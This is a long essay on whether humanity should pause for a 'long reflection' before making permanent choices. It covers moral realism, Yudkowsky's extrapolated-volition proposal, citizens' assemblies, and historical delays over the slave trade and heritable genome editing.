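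Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever defer to the selves they might become, and must create some of their values as they go. He still sees a use for reflection, because few of his possible idealised selves would, for example, devote themselves to eating bricks, and he might reasonably prefer the world that any of them would make to one he made without further thought. A society could likewise prefer to reflect because most of the likely results seem better than what it would do today. This case for a pause is much more modest than one that relies on reflection reaching a final answer.

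### How much the dispute matters

The example from the economists' model can show what a pause is worth in each case. A permanent project is worth +100 if view A is right and −100 if view B is right, and someone is 60 per cent confident in A, so acting at once has an expected value of 20. For an anti-realist, a view is "right" here if it matches what people would value after reflection. The probabilities in the table are invented.

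| Case | Probability | Value of waiting, before delay cost |
|---|---|---|
| There is a truth and people find it | 30% | 60 |
| There is a truth and people converge on the wrong answer | 20% | −40 |
| There is no truth, but idealised values converge | 20% | 60 |
| There is no truth and idealised values diverge | 30% | 20 |

Waiting is worth 28 on average, so pausing is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 8. If people who missed the truth stayed undecided instead of agreeing on the wrong answer, that limit would be 20. If people acted on their conclusions only half the time and otherwise went by the original odds, it would fall from 8 to 4.

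In this example, the case for waiting is the same whether people converge because there is a moral truth or because their values happen to agree. An anti-realist who expects convergence has more reason to wait than a realist who expects people to agree on a mistake. The table's assumption about divergence is rather pessimistic, since people whose values diverged might still agree on a compromise.

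*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 defence, says that its argument doesn't depend on realism. Even if beauty isn't objective, anyone who wanted to make the universe as beautiful as possible would still do well to think carefully first. This is convincing for one person, but if a thousand people think carefully about beauty, each may get better at producing what they like while their tastes grow further apart.

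Divergence harms some moral views more than others. On the total view, the best minds or experiences might be far more valuable than their nearest rivals, so a society that agreed on nearly everything could still lose most of the possible value. *For A Deep Reflection* gives the example of a world with enormous numbers of barely happy people. The total view might recommend this world, but it would be terrible on a critical-level view, which counts a life as a gain only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. People with suffering-focused views need less agreement because they mainly want others to avoid causing agony, and people can agree on that without agreeing on what the best life is like. They would still lose if others decided that greater happiness justified some agony.

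Forethought recommends acting mainly on the assumption that people, aliens and AI systems would largely converge in their moral views in good conditions, because more is at stake if they would. Without convergence, someone with a billionth of all power who increased it a hundredfold could improve the future by about one part in a million of what they would achieve with total control. With convergence, raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 might do as much. MacAskill adds that he would probably care more about the scale of the future if people converge. People with smaller-scale concerns, including many with a person-affecting view, have less reason to act on this assumption.

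### Doubt about morality and confidence in realism

A realist might argue for a long reflection by saying they are sure there is a moral truth but don't know what it is. Gloor (2022), in *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, finds this combination puzzling and asks how people can be confident that the moral truth exists if they can't see it clearly.

Realists can point to claims that seem self-evident, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong. Gloor accepts that nearly everyone finds such claims compelling, but they don't settle whether creating happy people is good or what wellbeing consists of. A realist could answer that the rest of morality may be hidden from us forever. Gloor finds this unintelligible, and adds that truths nobody could ever learn would make no practical difference, so they would give us no reason to spend 10,000 years looking for them.

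A better reply is that people can know something is there before they know what it is. If you glimpse a big grey animal behind the bushes, you can be sure it is there without knowing whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino. Early chemists and mathematicians may have been in a similar position. Gloor answers that chemistry and mathematics now have agreed methods, whereas moral philosophers disagree even about basic concepts. A cave-dweller's idea of "counting and things related to it" was too vague to settle whether geometry was included. Gloor suggests that in ethics there may be nothing more definite to discover behind our vague idea of the subject.

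This weakens the claim that doubt about morality is a reason to search for the truth, because anyone with that much doubt should probably also doubt that there is a truth to find. It doesn't refute realism, since alchemists also lacked agreed methods and there was still something for them to discover. One reader pointed out that a person can include anti-realism among the views they are unsure about. Gloor had no objection, because he was arguing against confident realism.

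His argument counts against the claim that the long reflection suits everyone. On his account, the people with the best grounds for confidence in a moral truth are those who can see clearly what it is, and they have the least reason to wait.

Gloor calls a reflection strategy conservative if it protects some convictions from the start, and open-minded if it puts learning first. If moral realism is true, people should form convictions when the answer becomes clear, but if it is false, that may never happen. Gloor compares this to athletic fitness, which a marathon runner and a sprinter have in different ways. An athlete who wants to be fit can study fitness for years without discovering which of the two is fitter, and eventually has to choose what to train for.

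In a long reflection, humanity as a whole would keep an open mind about moral questions, so people with firm convictions would want to write some of those convictions into the rules before it started.

### People who think the answer is already known

In the 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill worried that most people were simple relativists who would never ask what they really ought to do. When the interviewer suggested that most people were theological moral realists, he agreed, and said that he had been thinking of well-educated Westerners. His concession means that the typical participant in a long reflection would believe that God has already revealed the moral truth, rather than being a doubter hoping to find it.

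Suppose a religious community believes that God forbids people to redesign the human body. It wants a permanent ban, but a plan that postpones permanent choices can offer only a temporary one while everybody debates whether the command is right. For these believers, the pause may delay obedience, and they may feel that treating God's command as a hypothesis is already disobedience.

Secular convictions can lead to the same demand. Most defenders of reflection would accept a permanent ban on slavery, so they too seem to think some moral answers are already known. If they accept that ban, they need a reason to refuse the religious community's, and appealing to the correctness of their own view would not be neutral.

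*Reading List Preview*, by a religious blogger who likes the idea of a rational search for the best values, warns that treating reflectiveness as the test of good values is a major assumption. Highly reflective people may decide that anyone who still disagrees with them hasn't thought enough, and lose sympathy for that person. The blogger adds that people disagree about what reason is. Some think all evidence has to fit together, while others think one experience or basic belief can rightly override the rest. A debate that weighs revelation as one piece of evidence among many already assumes the first view.

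Firm believers can be open to inquiry. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill describes how Catholic theologians argued about what to do when priests disagreed. Some thought an act was allowed if it was probably permissible, while others thought people should avoid anything that might be wrong. A third group weighed the disagreement against the severity of the possible sin, which is close to what MacAskill recommends. Such believers might welcome centuries of reflection on hard cases, as long as it didn't put their central doctrines to a vote.

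Defenders can reply that a pause would let believers obey God in their own lives and would restrict only permanent choices made on everyone's behalf. That should satisfy people whose faith mainly concerns their own conduct, but not those who think that God's commands apply to whole societies or that other people's souls are at risk.

### The argument from past moral error

The main argument against such confidence is that confident people have often been badly wrong. Besides Aristotle's defence of slavery, 80,000 Hours cites Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy who thought women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. *For A Deep Reflection* applies the point to space. If people had settled other stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and sixty years ago they would have taken segregation. Earlier societies also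 believed they had avoided serious moral error, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to have done so.

This is a strong reason not to make today's values permanent, but a weaker reason to expect reflection to correct them, because Aristotle and Kant had reflected on ethics more than almost anyone. MacAskill says moral mistakes are easy to make because ethics gives no empirical feedback. A society that did nothing but think would have the same problem. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that every step of an argument may contain an error, so long reasoning without practical tests is dangerous. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, an argument with 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. The reader would prefer people to reflect while they expand.

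MacAskill suggests judging moral theories by the bold claims their supporters made, as a partial substitute for practical tests. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the classical utilitarians, supported votes and education for women when most people didn't, so they do much better than Kant. But this test judges the past by present values, so it would hardly persuade someone who thinks present values are mistaken. *Reading List Preview* makes the general point that people can observe moral change but can't call it progress unless they already know something about what better morals look like.

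Even a list of past moral errors favours some moral views over others. In a comment on Wei Dai's 2026 essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one reader wondered whether humanity should commit itself to that year's values as a safeguard, but admitted that past civilisations that did this would probably have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives. Many people would agree that requiring wives to obey was an error, but billions of them would not say the same of worshipping God.

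A believer can also accept that human moral judgement is unreliable, but conclude that it may therefore be wiser to trust revelation than to organise a very long discussion among humans. Many opponents of slavery didn't wait for philosophers to agree, and their certainty that it was a sin helped to end it. The weakness of this reply is that many slaveholders were equally certain and quoted the same Bible, and their conviction had helped to sustain slavery.

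Wei Dai takes human fallibility further than most defenders of reflection. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists among human flaws a weakness for plausible philosophical arguments, which more time would not obviously cure. Ord replied in the comments that he endorses both a long reflection and a long self-correction, and sees them as parts of the same thing. He is optimistic because moral thought has improved so much over three thousand years, even though few people had the ability and freedom to pursue it. He thinks "we should get there" if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years.

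Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before it reflects. Wei Dai doubts that humanity can be safe while its flaws remain, because people might end the reflection early out of overconfidence or lock in a mistake. On that view, the early part of the reflection would itself be dangerous.

Both rely on past progress continuing, although Wei Dai calls that progress mysterious. If nobody knows what caused it, a pause might not preserve the cause. Another reader suggested that technology caused much of it, since machines made slaves less useful and gave people more time to think about ethics. If so, holding back technology might also slow moral progress. Ord would lower this risk by leaving the process informal, and he lists philosophy, politics, civil society and religion among the things that have driven moral improvement so far. Including religion gives believers a part in the reflection, but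 not the authority that many of them think their religion has.

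## Who takes part, from extrapolated volition to citizens' assemblies

Ord includes religion in the reflection, but someone would still have to decide which believers take part and how much their opinions count. They would have to make the same decisions about utilitarians, transhumanists and people who have never thought about moral philosophy. Under one proposal, an AI would work out what everyone alive would want. Under another, all of humanity would debate for millennia. Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose a few ordinary people by lottery. Each arrangement would give some moral views an initial advantage over others.

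### Calculating what humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should first find out what all of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. It would then act where those idealised wishes agreed.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become less hateful. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants, because the man Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it.

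If this worked, it would avoid most of the harm from delay that a long reflection would cause. An AI might estimate where centuries of moral growth would lead without making anyone live through them, so people with a person-affecting view would have much less reason to object. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would provide emergency first aid and a breathing space, but he thought people should go on inventing their own philosophies rather than leave all of humanity's thinking to it.

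The AI would count everyone alive when it started, which was about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote. He opposes giving extra weight to the wise and kind, because whoever defined wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. He defends counting everyone by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear making a mistake with such an AI. He would advise them to include all of humanity, so he has to follow the same advice himself. They would also want him to include everyone, since they could hardly persuade him to include only Muslims.

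This is a good argument for people who admit they might be wrong. But the terrorists in Yudkowsky's example accept the arrangement partly because they expect everybody to conclude, after enough thought, that Islam is true. If they doubted that, they would have much less reason to cooperate.

### What would happen to minorities

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear wish shared by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one shared by 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but if the AI multiplied numbers by strength, the 10 per cent would have to care more than six times as much to prevail. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't fill our lives with them.

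Both rules would help people with suffering-focused views, who are few but feel strongly and mainly want to prevent things. Later in the same essay, however, Yudkowsky doubted that the rules should be built in from the start. He feared that if the AI began by requiring compromise, people would find it almost impossible to change that requirement, because changing it would also take compromise.

Without such rules, minorities have less protection. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20 per cent of people turn out to be nice, even after the AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with a computer use it however they liked, even to create and torture innocent minds. None of the voters would suffer under this rule, so only the nice 20 per cent would object. The majority might even take away the minority's votes.

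He calls this "a real possibility", but he refuses to prevent it with a bill of rights because he thinks he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He considers one safeguard called a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the AI off before its final launch, but would have no right to steer it.

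Someone who fears s-risks above all would find one judge little protection against a future full of tortured minds. Yudkowsky is right that a bill of rights would favour the views of whoever wrote it. But a ban on torture is about as uncontroversial as a moral rule can be, and it is hard to believe such a ban would be among the three mistakes.

### Ten billion people in one debate

Including everyone, as in MacAskill's picture of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, would not give everyone equal influence. If they spoke one at a time, each person would get about 32 seconds, so nearly all the discussion would have to take place in smaller groups. Someone would then decide which of the groups' ideas reached everybody else. People who wrote well, had influential friends and spoke a major language would have an advantage.

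Professional philosophers would probably gain a lot of influence from a pause for reflection. In the interviews that MichaelA excerpts, Robert Wiblin joked about handing whole planets over to academic philosophy, and MacAskill said it was not very surprising that a philosopher would suggest a million years of philosophy. MacAskill concedes that this may look self-serving, and appeals to moral uncertainty in reply. Moral uncertainty is a reason for somebody to do moral philosophy, but it doesn't show that philosophers should have more influence than nurses or priests.

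Philosophers' influence would matter because their views are unusual. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers collected answers from 1,785 philosophers, most of them men and most working in English. Sixty-seven per cent accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19 per cent towards theism, whereas about three-quarters of the world's people identify with a religion. About 45 per cent thought it was wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, although most people eat it. A reflection led by philosophers would therefore start out much less religious and much more opposed to eating meat than one led by a random sample of humanity. It wouldn't necessarily favour utilitarians, since only about a third of the philosophers leaned towards consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results.

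In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public about happiness and suffering in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, so they gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. They also thought it was good to create new happy people, which fits the total view better than the person-affecting view. Ordinary people therefore seem to combine parts of views that philosophers treat as separate.

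Oddly, many participants preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world, provided the newcomers were slightly less miserable and so raised the average. Participants put more weight on total welfare when the experimenters prompted them to reflect. This is some evidence that reflection moves people towards the total view, but the choice was between total and average welfare. It doesn't show that people who reflect care less about suffering, since someone who cared only about minimising total suffering would also refuse to add more suffering people.

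### A lottery for the whole world

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people chosen by lottery to study a question and make recommendations. The Global Assembly of 2021 was the first to try this with the whole world, on how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how the selection worked.

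A computer first picked 100 points on the map, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. At each point, a local organisation was supposed to recruit four to six people living within 200 kilometres, which produced a pool of 675. A second lottery chose one person for each point so that the members together resembled the world's population in sex, age, education and attitude to climate change. About a third of the members had never gone to school or had left before the age of 12.

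According to the organisers' summary, Global Assembly (2022), 99 people took part and 98 stayed to the end. They met online for 68 hours over twelve weeks, mostly in small groups. By majority vote they approved a seven-point declaration, which called on governments to enforce the Paris climate agreement, share the burden fairly between rich and poor countries and support poorer people through the change to clean energy. The share of members who were very interested in the climate and ecological crisis rose from 53 to 69 per cent, and the share with little or no interest in politics fell from 49 to 29 per cent.

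So people with very little schooling can help discuss a complicated worldwide problem. But an assembly of 100 is small. If one person in a hundred holds a particular moral view, a random group of 100 has about a 37 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. With 460 members, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A larger assembly would be especially important for people with unusual views, who can't rely on others to make their case. The lottery also missed Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change affects most.

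The selection was less random than planned. Some recruiters chose friends or people they had worked with, partly because the pandemic made it hard to knock on doors. One recruiter in a Latin American city wouldn't approach strangers in the street because they might be criminals. People with links to charities and community groups therefore had a better chance of being in the pool.

Curato and colleagues also found that the members' backgrounds varied more than their opinions did. Although 32 per cent had said that climate change was not a global crisis, nobody seems to have argued this in the discussions. Some may never have held a firm opinion, since many members felt they knew too little to answer the recruiters' question. Radical criticism of capitalism was also missing. The same ideas were scarce among the nine experts who advised on the reading material. These experts chose to focus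 on what people could do within five years, and Curato and colleagues suspect that this choice narrowed the debate.

The advisers to a long reflection would face a similar choice about how far ahead to ask people to plan. If they asked about the next five years, hardly anyone would discuss how many people should live in other galaxies, but if they asked about the next billion, people might spend little time on today's farms. Even if a fair lottery chose the participants, either instruction would influence the result before anyone had made an argument.

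Many members thought of the assembly as a class, with the experts as authorities and the discussion leaders as teachers. One member proudly told an interviewer that the "teacher" had praised them. This was natural, since the members had joined to learn, but pupils don't often challenge what they are taught. The evaluation concentrated on disadvantaged members, and wealthier ones may have been more willing to argue. Its lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, which, if anything, makes the criticism more credible.

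### Who gets heard

The political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) had predicted this sort of trouble in *Against Deliberation*. She drew on studies of American juries, in which everyone formally has an equal say. Women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less than well-off white men, and other jurors were more likely to interrupt them and almost never chose them as foreman. Sanders argued that asking for calm, general arguments favours people who already know how to make them. She proposed testimony instead, in which people describe their own experience without first having to show that what they say serves everyone's interest.

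The political theorist Iris Marion Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, criticised the idea that citizens should set aside their particular loyalties and look for what they have in common. People in different social positions know different things, and a group loses that knowledge if it asks everyone to speak as a citizen in general. Young wanted greetings, storytelling and rhetoric to count alongside argument. This would help a farmer who has lost a harvest, or a nun who can't separate her morality from her vows.

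Storytelling would also tend to favour suffering-focused and person-affecting views, while abstract argument and large numbers would favour the total view. A burn victim can describe their pain, and a film can show what happens to a pig, but the trillions of happy people who might live in other galaxies don't exist, so they have no experiences to describe. Including both storytelling and abstract argument seems better than choosing one, but nobody knows what mixture would be fair.

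Even a group that includes everyone may share assumptions that suit the powerful. Robertson (2001), in *Why Can't We Have It All?*, describes this as part of a later challenge from Young, who took up the case of activists who would rather protest than join the discussion. As Drake (2007) notes in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, Young concluded that democracy needs both activism and deliberation, though people can't usually do both at once. The organisers of a long reflection would have to decide how to treat someone who blocked the gates of a slaughterhouse instead of waiting for the debate to end. If they allowed only discussion, they would be asking much more of that person than of the slaughterhouse's owner.

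The political scientist Ian Shapiro, in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, objects that people with strong preferences and plenty of money can easily take over institutions designed for deliberation and then bargain for what they want. Yudkowsky wanted strong preferences to count for more, but his AI would measure their strength by examining people's minds. A real assembly would have to judge it by attendance, which over a century of meetings would favour people who have the money to keep coming.

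Deliberative democrats have replies to these criticisms. In *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, Talisse (2005) defends deliberation against Young's activists and raises difficulties for activism in return. John Dryzek, a political theorist, argued for a global citizens' assembly long before one existed. In a foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, he says that people should compare such an assembly with the other ways citizens can influence world politics, as well as with an ideal. Those alternatives mostly favour the rich and well connected even more than an assembly does.

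Deliberative polls also provide some reassuring evidence. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and a chance to talk in moderated small groups, and then survey them again. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 21 such polls in *Deliberative Distortions?* and found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or to adopt the opinions of their more privileged members. If anything, groups moved very slightly away from those opinions.

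This is evidence against the idea that the privileged always win, but the polls took place under favourable conditions. They were short, had trained moderators and didn't usually require the group to reach a decision. A long reflection would last for centuries and might end in the most important decision ever made, so powerful people would have far more reason to interfere. People would also be free to talk mainly with those who agreed with them, which tends to make opinions more extreme.

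The rule for reaching a decision also affects who is heard. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, ran experiments with small groups and found that women generally had less voice and authority than men. The gap disappeared when women were in the minority and the group had to agree unanimously, or when there were many women and the majority decided. Unanimity gives outnumbered people a reason to speak and others a reason to listen. But it would also let a few people who liked the pause keep it going forever, as Hanson fears. Organisers could require unanimity for permanent choices and let a majority set the other rules, but the total view would still lose if one person vetoed settling space.

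### Those who cannot take part

Citizens' assemblies draw their members by lottery only from people, although farmed animals outnumber people by more than ten to one. Yudkowsky suggests that future generations may see keeping chimpanzees in cages as we see slavery. Yet the AI he proposes would consult only humans at first, and they would decide whether chimpanzees should have a say in the next round. If people would care about chimpanzees after learning and thinking more, the AI would take this into account, but the animals' interests would still depend on human kindness, which Tomasik doesn't trust.

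It is hard to see how to include animals directly, because a chicken that knew more and thought faster would soon stop being much like a chicken. Yudkowsky sees the same difficulty with babies. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that developed only the baby's own wishes might turn it into a strange kind of super-infant while its parents grieved. He would let the rest of humanity decide what should happen to babies. Most adults have reasons to look after babies, since they love them and were once babies themselves, but these reasons don't apply to shrimp.

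The usual answer is to appoint someone to speak for those who can't. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one nominated by the government and one by Māori tribes with ties to the river. A 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies and review what they do but can't overrule them. An assembly could reserve seats for similar representatives. Even if they could only advise, they would ensure that somebody raised the interests of those they represent.

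But the choice of representative can settle the moral question. The Global Assembly's declaration recognised that nature has rights of its own. *Global Assembly demands climate action* adds that members wanted governments to make the destruction of ecosystems a crime. Conservationists and people who think most wild animals live badly would disagree about whether protecting ecosystems in this way helps a field mouse. Both could sincerely offer to represent the mouse, and the mouse couldn't choose between them. None of the seven points in the organisers' summary mentions farmed animals.

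Future people raise a harder problem, because the reflection would help to decide which of them exist. Someone with the total view would want many seats for the happy people who might live in other galaxies, while someone with a person-affecting view would give them none. Someone with a suffering-focused view would want seats for the future people who would suffer. In Vinding's imagined population of 10³² people, one in 100 million is in torment. If seats were allocated in proportion to population, an assembly would need 100 million members before the people in torment got one. An organiser can't allocate these seats without taking sides on population ethics, which is one of the main subjects the assembly is supposed to discuss.

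If people ever create digital minds, those minds might be able to speak for themselves, but counting them fairly would be difficult. If every copy got a vote, a mind could win a vote by copying itself a million times overnight. If each set of copies shared one vote, a million copies that had each been harmed might count as one victim. Their makers could also design them to say that they were content. In the PhilPapers Survey, 39 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, so experts would disagree about whether to include them.

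It may be easier to protect these groups with limits than with votes. Organisers could forbid the assembly to approve anything that would cause extreme suffering to beings without a vote, unless a large majority was convinced that those beings couldn't suffer. This would require much less agreement than deciding how many seats should represent chickens. Suffering-focused people would gain most from such a limit, and people with the total view would lose little unless their plans involved extreme suffering. The limit would still be a moral rule written in advance, and farmers who are sure that chickens don't matter would have good reason to object that they hadn't been consulted.

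## Two historical pauses: the slave trade and heritable genome editing

Rules that protect people without a vote do little good if they take effect too late. In 1792, Britain's House of Commons voted by a large majority to end the trade in enslaved Africans gradually. British ships carried captives across the Atlantic for another fifteen years. In a very different case, most scientists have since 2015 held back from altering human embryos in ways that later generations would inherit.

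Neither delay can prove anything about a pause lasting centuries. The delay in abolishing the slave trade prolonged an existing practice, while the pause on heritable genome editing postponed a new one. A long reflection might do both, by delaying the settlement of space while factory farming continued.

### The vote for gradual abolition

William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the trade in Parliament, lost his first motion in April 1791 by 163 votes to 88. By the time he tried again on 2 April 1792, the Commons had received 508 petitions for abolition, according to *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*, a report of the speeches printed that year. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually" to the motion. Later that month he suggested ending the trade in 1800, but other members wanted an earlier date.

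| Question in April 1792 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the matter | 87 | 234 |
| Add "gradually" | 193 | 125 |
| Abolish the trade gradually | 230 | 85 |
| End it on 1 January 1793 | 109 | 158 |
| End it in 1795 | 121 | 161 |
| End it on 1 January 1796 | 151 | 132 |

Dundas said he had always opposed the slave trade and differed from Wilberforce only about how to end it. He argued that Parliament had encouraged people to invest in the West Indies and so ought to treat those investors gently, and that foreign ships might supply the islands with captives if British ships stopped. He wanted first to encourage births among the enslaved and to educate their children, who would be born free but would work for some years to repay the cost. He said this would prove "gradually and experimentally" that the islands could manage without new captives, whereas both sides in the debate were relying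 on theory.

His own examples suggested that no such experiment was necessary, since in both cases going ahead had shown the fears to be unfounded. Opponents of freeing Scotland's bound colliers had predicted that coal would become ruinously expensive, but the worry vanished within a year of the reform. Liverpool merchants had expected rules about conditions on slave ships to ruin them, and one of the city's representatives now admitted that they had been wrong.

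Charles James Fox, the leading opposition politician, said that one could no more trade in slaves with moderation than murder a family with moderation. He also distrusted promises to abolish the trade at some unspecified later date, because members who wouldn't abolish it now could give the same reasons whenever somebody proposed a date. He argued that those who wanted to wait twenty years might as well ask for a thousand.

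William Pitt, the prime minister and a close friend of Dundas, argued that much of the evidence was already available. He calculated that births in the islands nearly equalled deaths, and that many of the deaths were among newly arrived Africans. The assembly of Grenada had reported that enslaved people did as much work in an afternoon for themselves as in a whole day for their masters. Pitt thought the treatment of enslaved people could not improve until imports stopped, because planters justified their harshness by the danger that new captives would revolt. If he was right, the delay would prevent the improvements that Dundas was waiting for.

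Wilberforce too was a gradualist about slavery itself. He told the Commons that the enslaved were not yet capable of freedom, and Parliament didn't free them until the 1830s. In an 1823 parliamentary speech recorded in Hansard, a member claimed that an emancipation bill from Dundas's time would by then have freed half the slaves in the West Indies. His claim illustrates how carrying out a slow plan can do more good than repeatedly postponing a better one.

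### Fifteen more years

The House of Lords voted by 63 to 36 to hear its own evidence, listened to witnesses for six days and then let the matter drop. In February 1793, France declared war on Britain. Many politicians now associated reform with the French Revolution, and the uprising of enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, present-day Haiti, had frightened them further.

In February 1795, Wilberforce asked the Commons to honour its own deadline, but members voted 78 to 61 to postpone the question. Dundas told them that ending the trade in 1796 would not give merchants and planters enough time. A new bill failed at its last stage in the Commons in March 1796, by 74 votes to 70, while ten or twelve of its usual supporters were in the country or at the opera. In 1804, a speaker recorded in Hansard complained that Parliament had never followed up the resolutions of 1792. Parliament passed abolition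 in 1807, by 100 votes to 36 in the Lords and 283 to 16 in the Commons.

From 1793, British ships made over 2,000 more slaving voyages and carried more than 583,000 people. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, takes these figures from SlaveVoyages, a database of the Atlantic slave trade. They are estimates, since SlaveVoyages infers the size of the whole trade from recorded voyages. The people carried on these later voyages made up almost a fifth of all those British ships carried between 1628 and 1808.

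If the ships carried people at a steady rate, about 460,000 of them crossed after 1 January 1796, the date the Commons had chosen, and about 300,000 after the start of 1800, the date Dundas had proposed. Missing the deadline therefore did much more harm than the grace period would have done.

The delay also gave the government a reason to prolong it. Between 1795 and 1808, the army bought about 13,400 enslaved men for its West India regiments, and the state became the largest single buyer. Planters wanted the extra years to import enough people, especially women and girls, to keep their workforce growing after the trade ended. Mullen notes that Dundas's proposals set maximum ages of 20 for male captives and 16 for female ones, so African teenagers and children would have borne most of the harm of easing the transition for planters.

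### Whether Dundas delayed abolition

The argument about Dundas continues in Edinburgh, where a plaque on his monument blames him for the enslavement of more than half a million people. A committee involving one of his descendants removed the original in September 2023, and the council installed a replacement the following March (The Edinburgh Reporter, *Dundas relative hits out at ‘farce’ after replacement plaque installed*, 2024).

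Mullen thinks Dundas was instrumental in delaying abolition. Within days of the vote for gradual abolition, London merchants with Jamaican interests were negotiating with him. In 1794, he told Wilberforce that he had used "all the influence I possess" to keep the question from being raised during the war. After the vote in March 1796, the planters' society thanked him for his speech. Above all, his plans depended on the cooperation of planter-dominated colonial assemblies, which would never have agreed.

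McCarthy replies in *Bad History* (2022) that no single politician could have kept the trade going. The king, the Lords and powerful commercial interests opposed abolition, and the Treasury needed revenue from the Caribbean to pay for the war. MPs were free to vote as they liked, and in 1796 only 12 Scottish MPs voted against the bill while 31 didn't vote, which is hardly evidence that Dundas controlled them. McCarthy also cites the historian Dale Porter, who thought Dundas's plan would have ended the trade by 1800 whether or not the planters cooperated.

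McCarthy (2023), in *Historians, Activists and Britain’s Slave Trade Abolition Debate*, leaves aside whether Dundas was an abolitionist and asks only whether he can be held accountable for the delay. His amendment can also be considered separately from what he did later. If all 85 members who opposed any abolition voted for "gradually" as the lesser evil, then about 108 moderates voted with them, against 125 members who wanted abolition at once. Without the amendment, Wilberforce would have needed roughly a third of the moderates for a majority. That was not plainly impossible, and some historians think a better parliamentary manager could have won abolition by 1793.

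But Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's agent in London, believed his side would have defeated the motion if Dundas had not added what Fuller called a "fatal word". Wilberforce thought no bill could have got through the Lords. Mullen himself accepts that the amendment was an important precondition for abolition, and it may well have been the most that could pass in 1792. The case against Dundas is stronger for 1795 and 1796, when the deadline was close and he argued against keeping to it. Even then, the Lords might have blocked the bill without him, so nobody can say how many of the 583,000 people he could have saved.

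### Holding off on edited babies

CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made editing a human embryo's genes realistic in the 2010s. An early enough edit reaches nearly every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit it. In December 2015, an international summit in Washington concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The summit supported laboratory research in the meantime.

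In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the girls bore the risks of editing for very little benefit. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

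The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium, or temporary ban, on the birth of gene-edited children. They suggested that governments allow no such births for perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Critics such as the stem-cell scientist George Daley preferred to work out what standards a first use should meet. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

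### The families who wait

Supporters of editing often point to families with inherited diseases, but clinics can already help most of these families by testing embryos and transferring one without the disease. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only when both copies are faulty, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being affected. With five embryos, the chance that all of them are affected is about one in a thousand. But if both parents have the disease, every embryo will normally be affected, so testing can't find a healthy one to transfer.

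Such couples are rare, but a moratorium could deprive them of the chance of a healthy child genetically related to both of them. A woman who was 32 at the time of the Washington summit was 42 when the call came for another ten years. She could use a donor's eggs or adopt, but people would disagree about whether that was a small sacrifice. In 2022, a British citizens' jury brought together 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions, and 17 of them voted for the government to consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions. A jury of disability activists or bishops might have voted differently.

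On a person-affecting view, this loss falls mainly on the would-be parents, since a child who is never conceived is not worse off. On a suffering-focused view, the effect of the delay depends on what couples do instead. If they use a donor, the delay need not cause a child any suffering, but it may if they risk passing on the disease. On the total view, a few years' delay to a rare procedure hardly matters, unless editing could eventually make most people much healthier.

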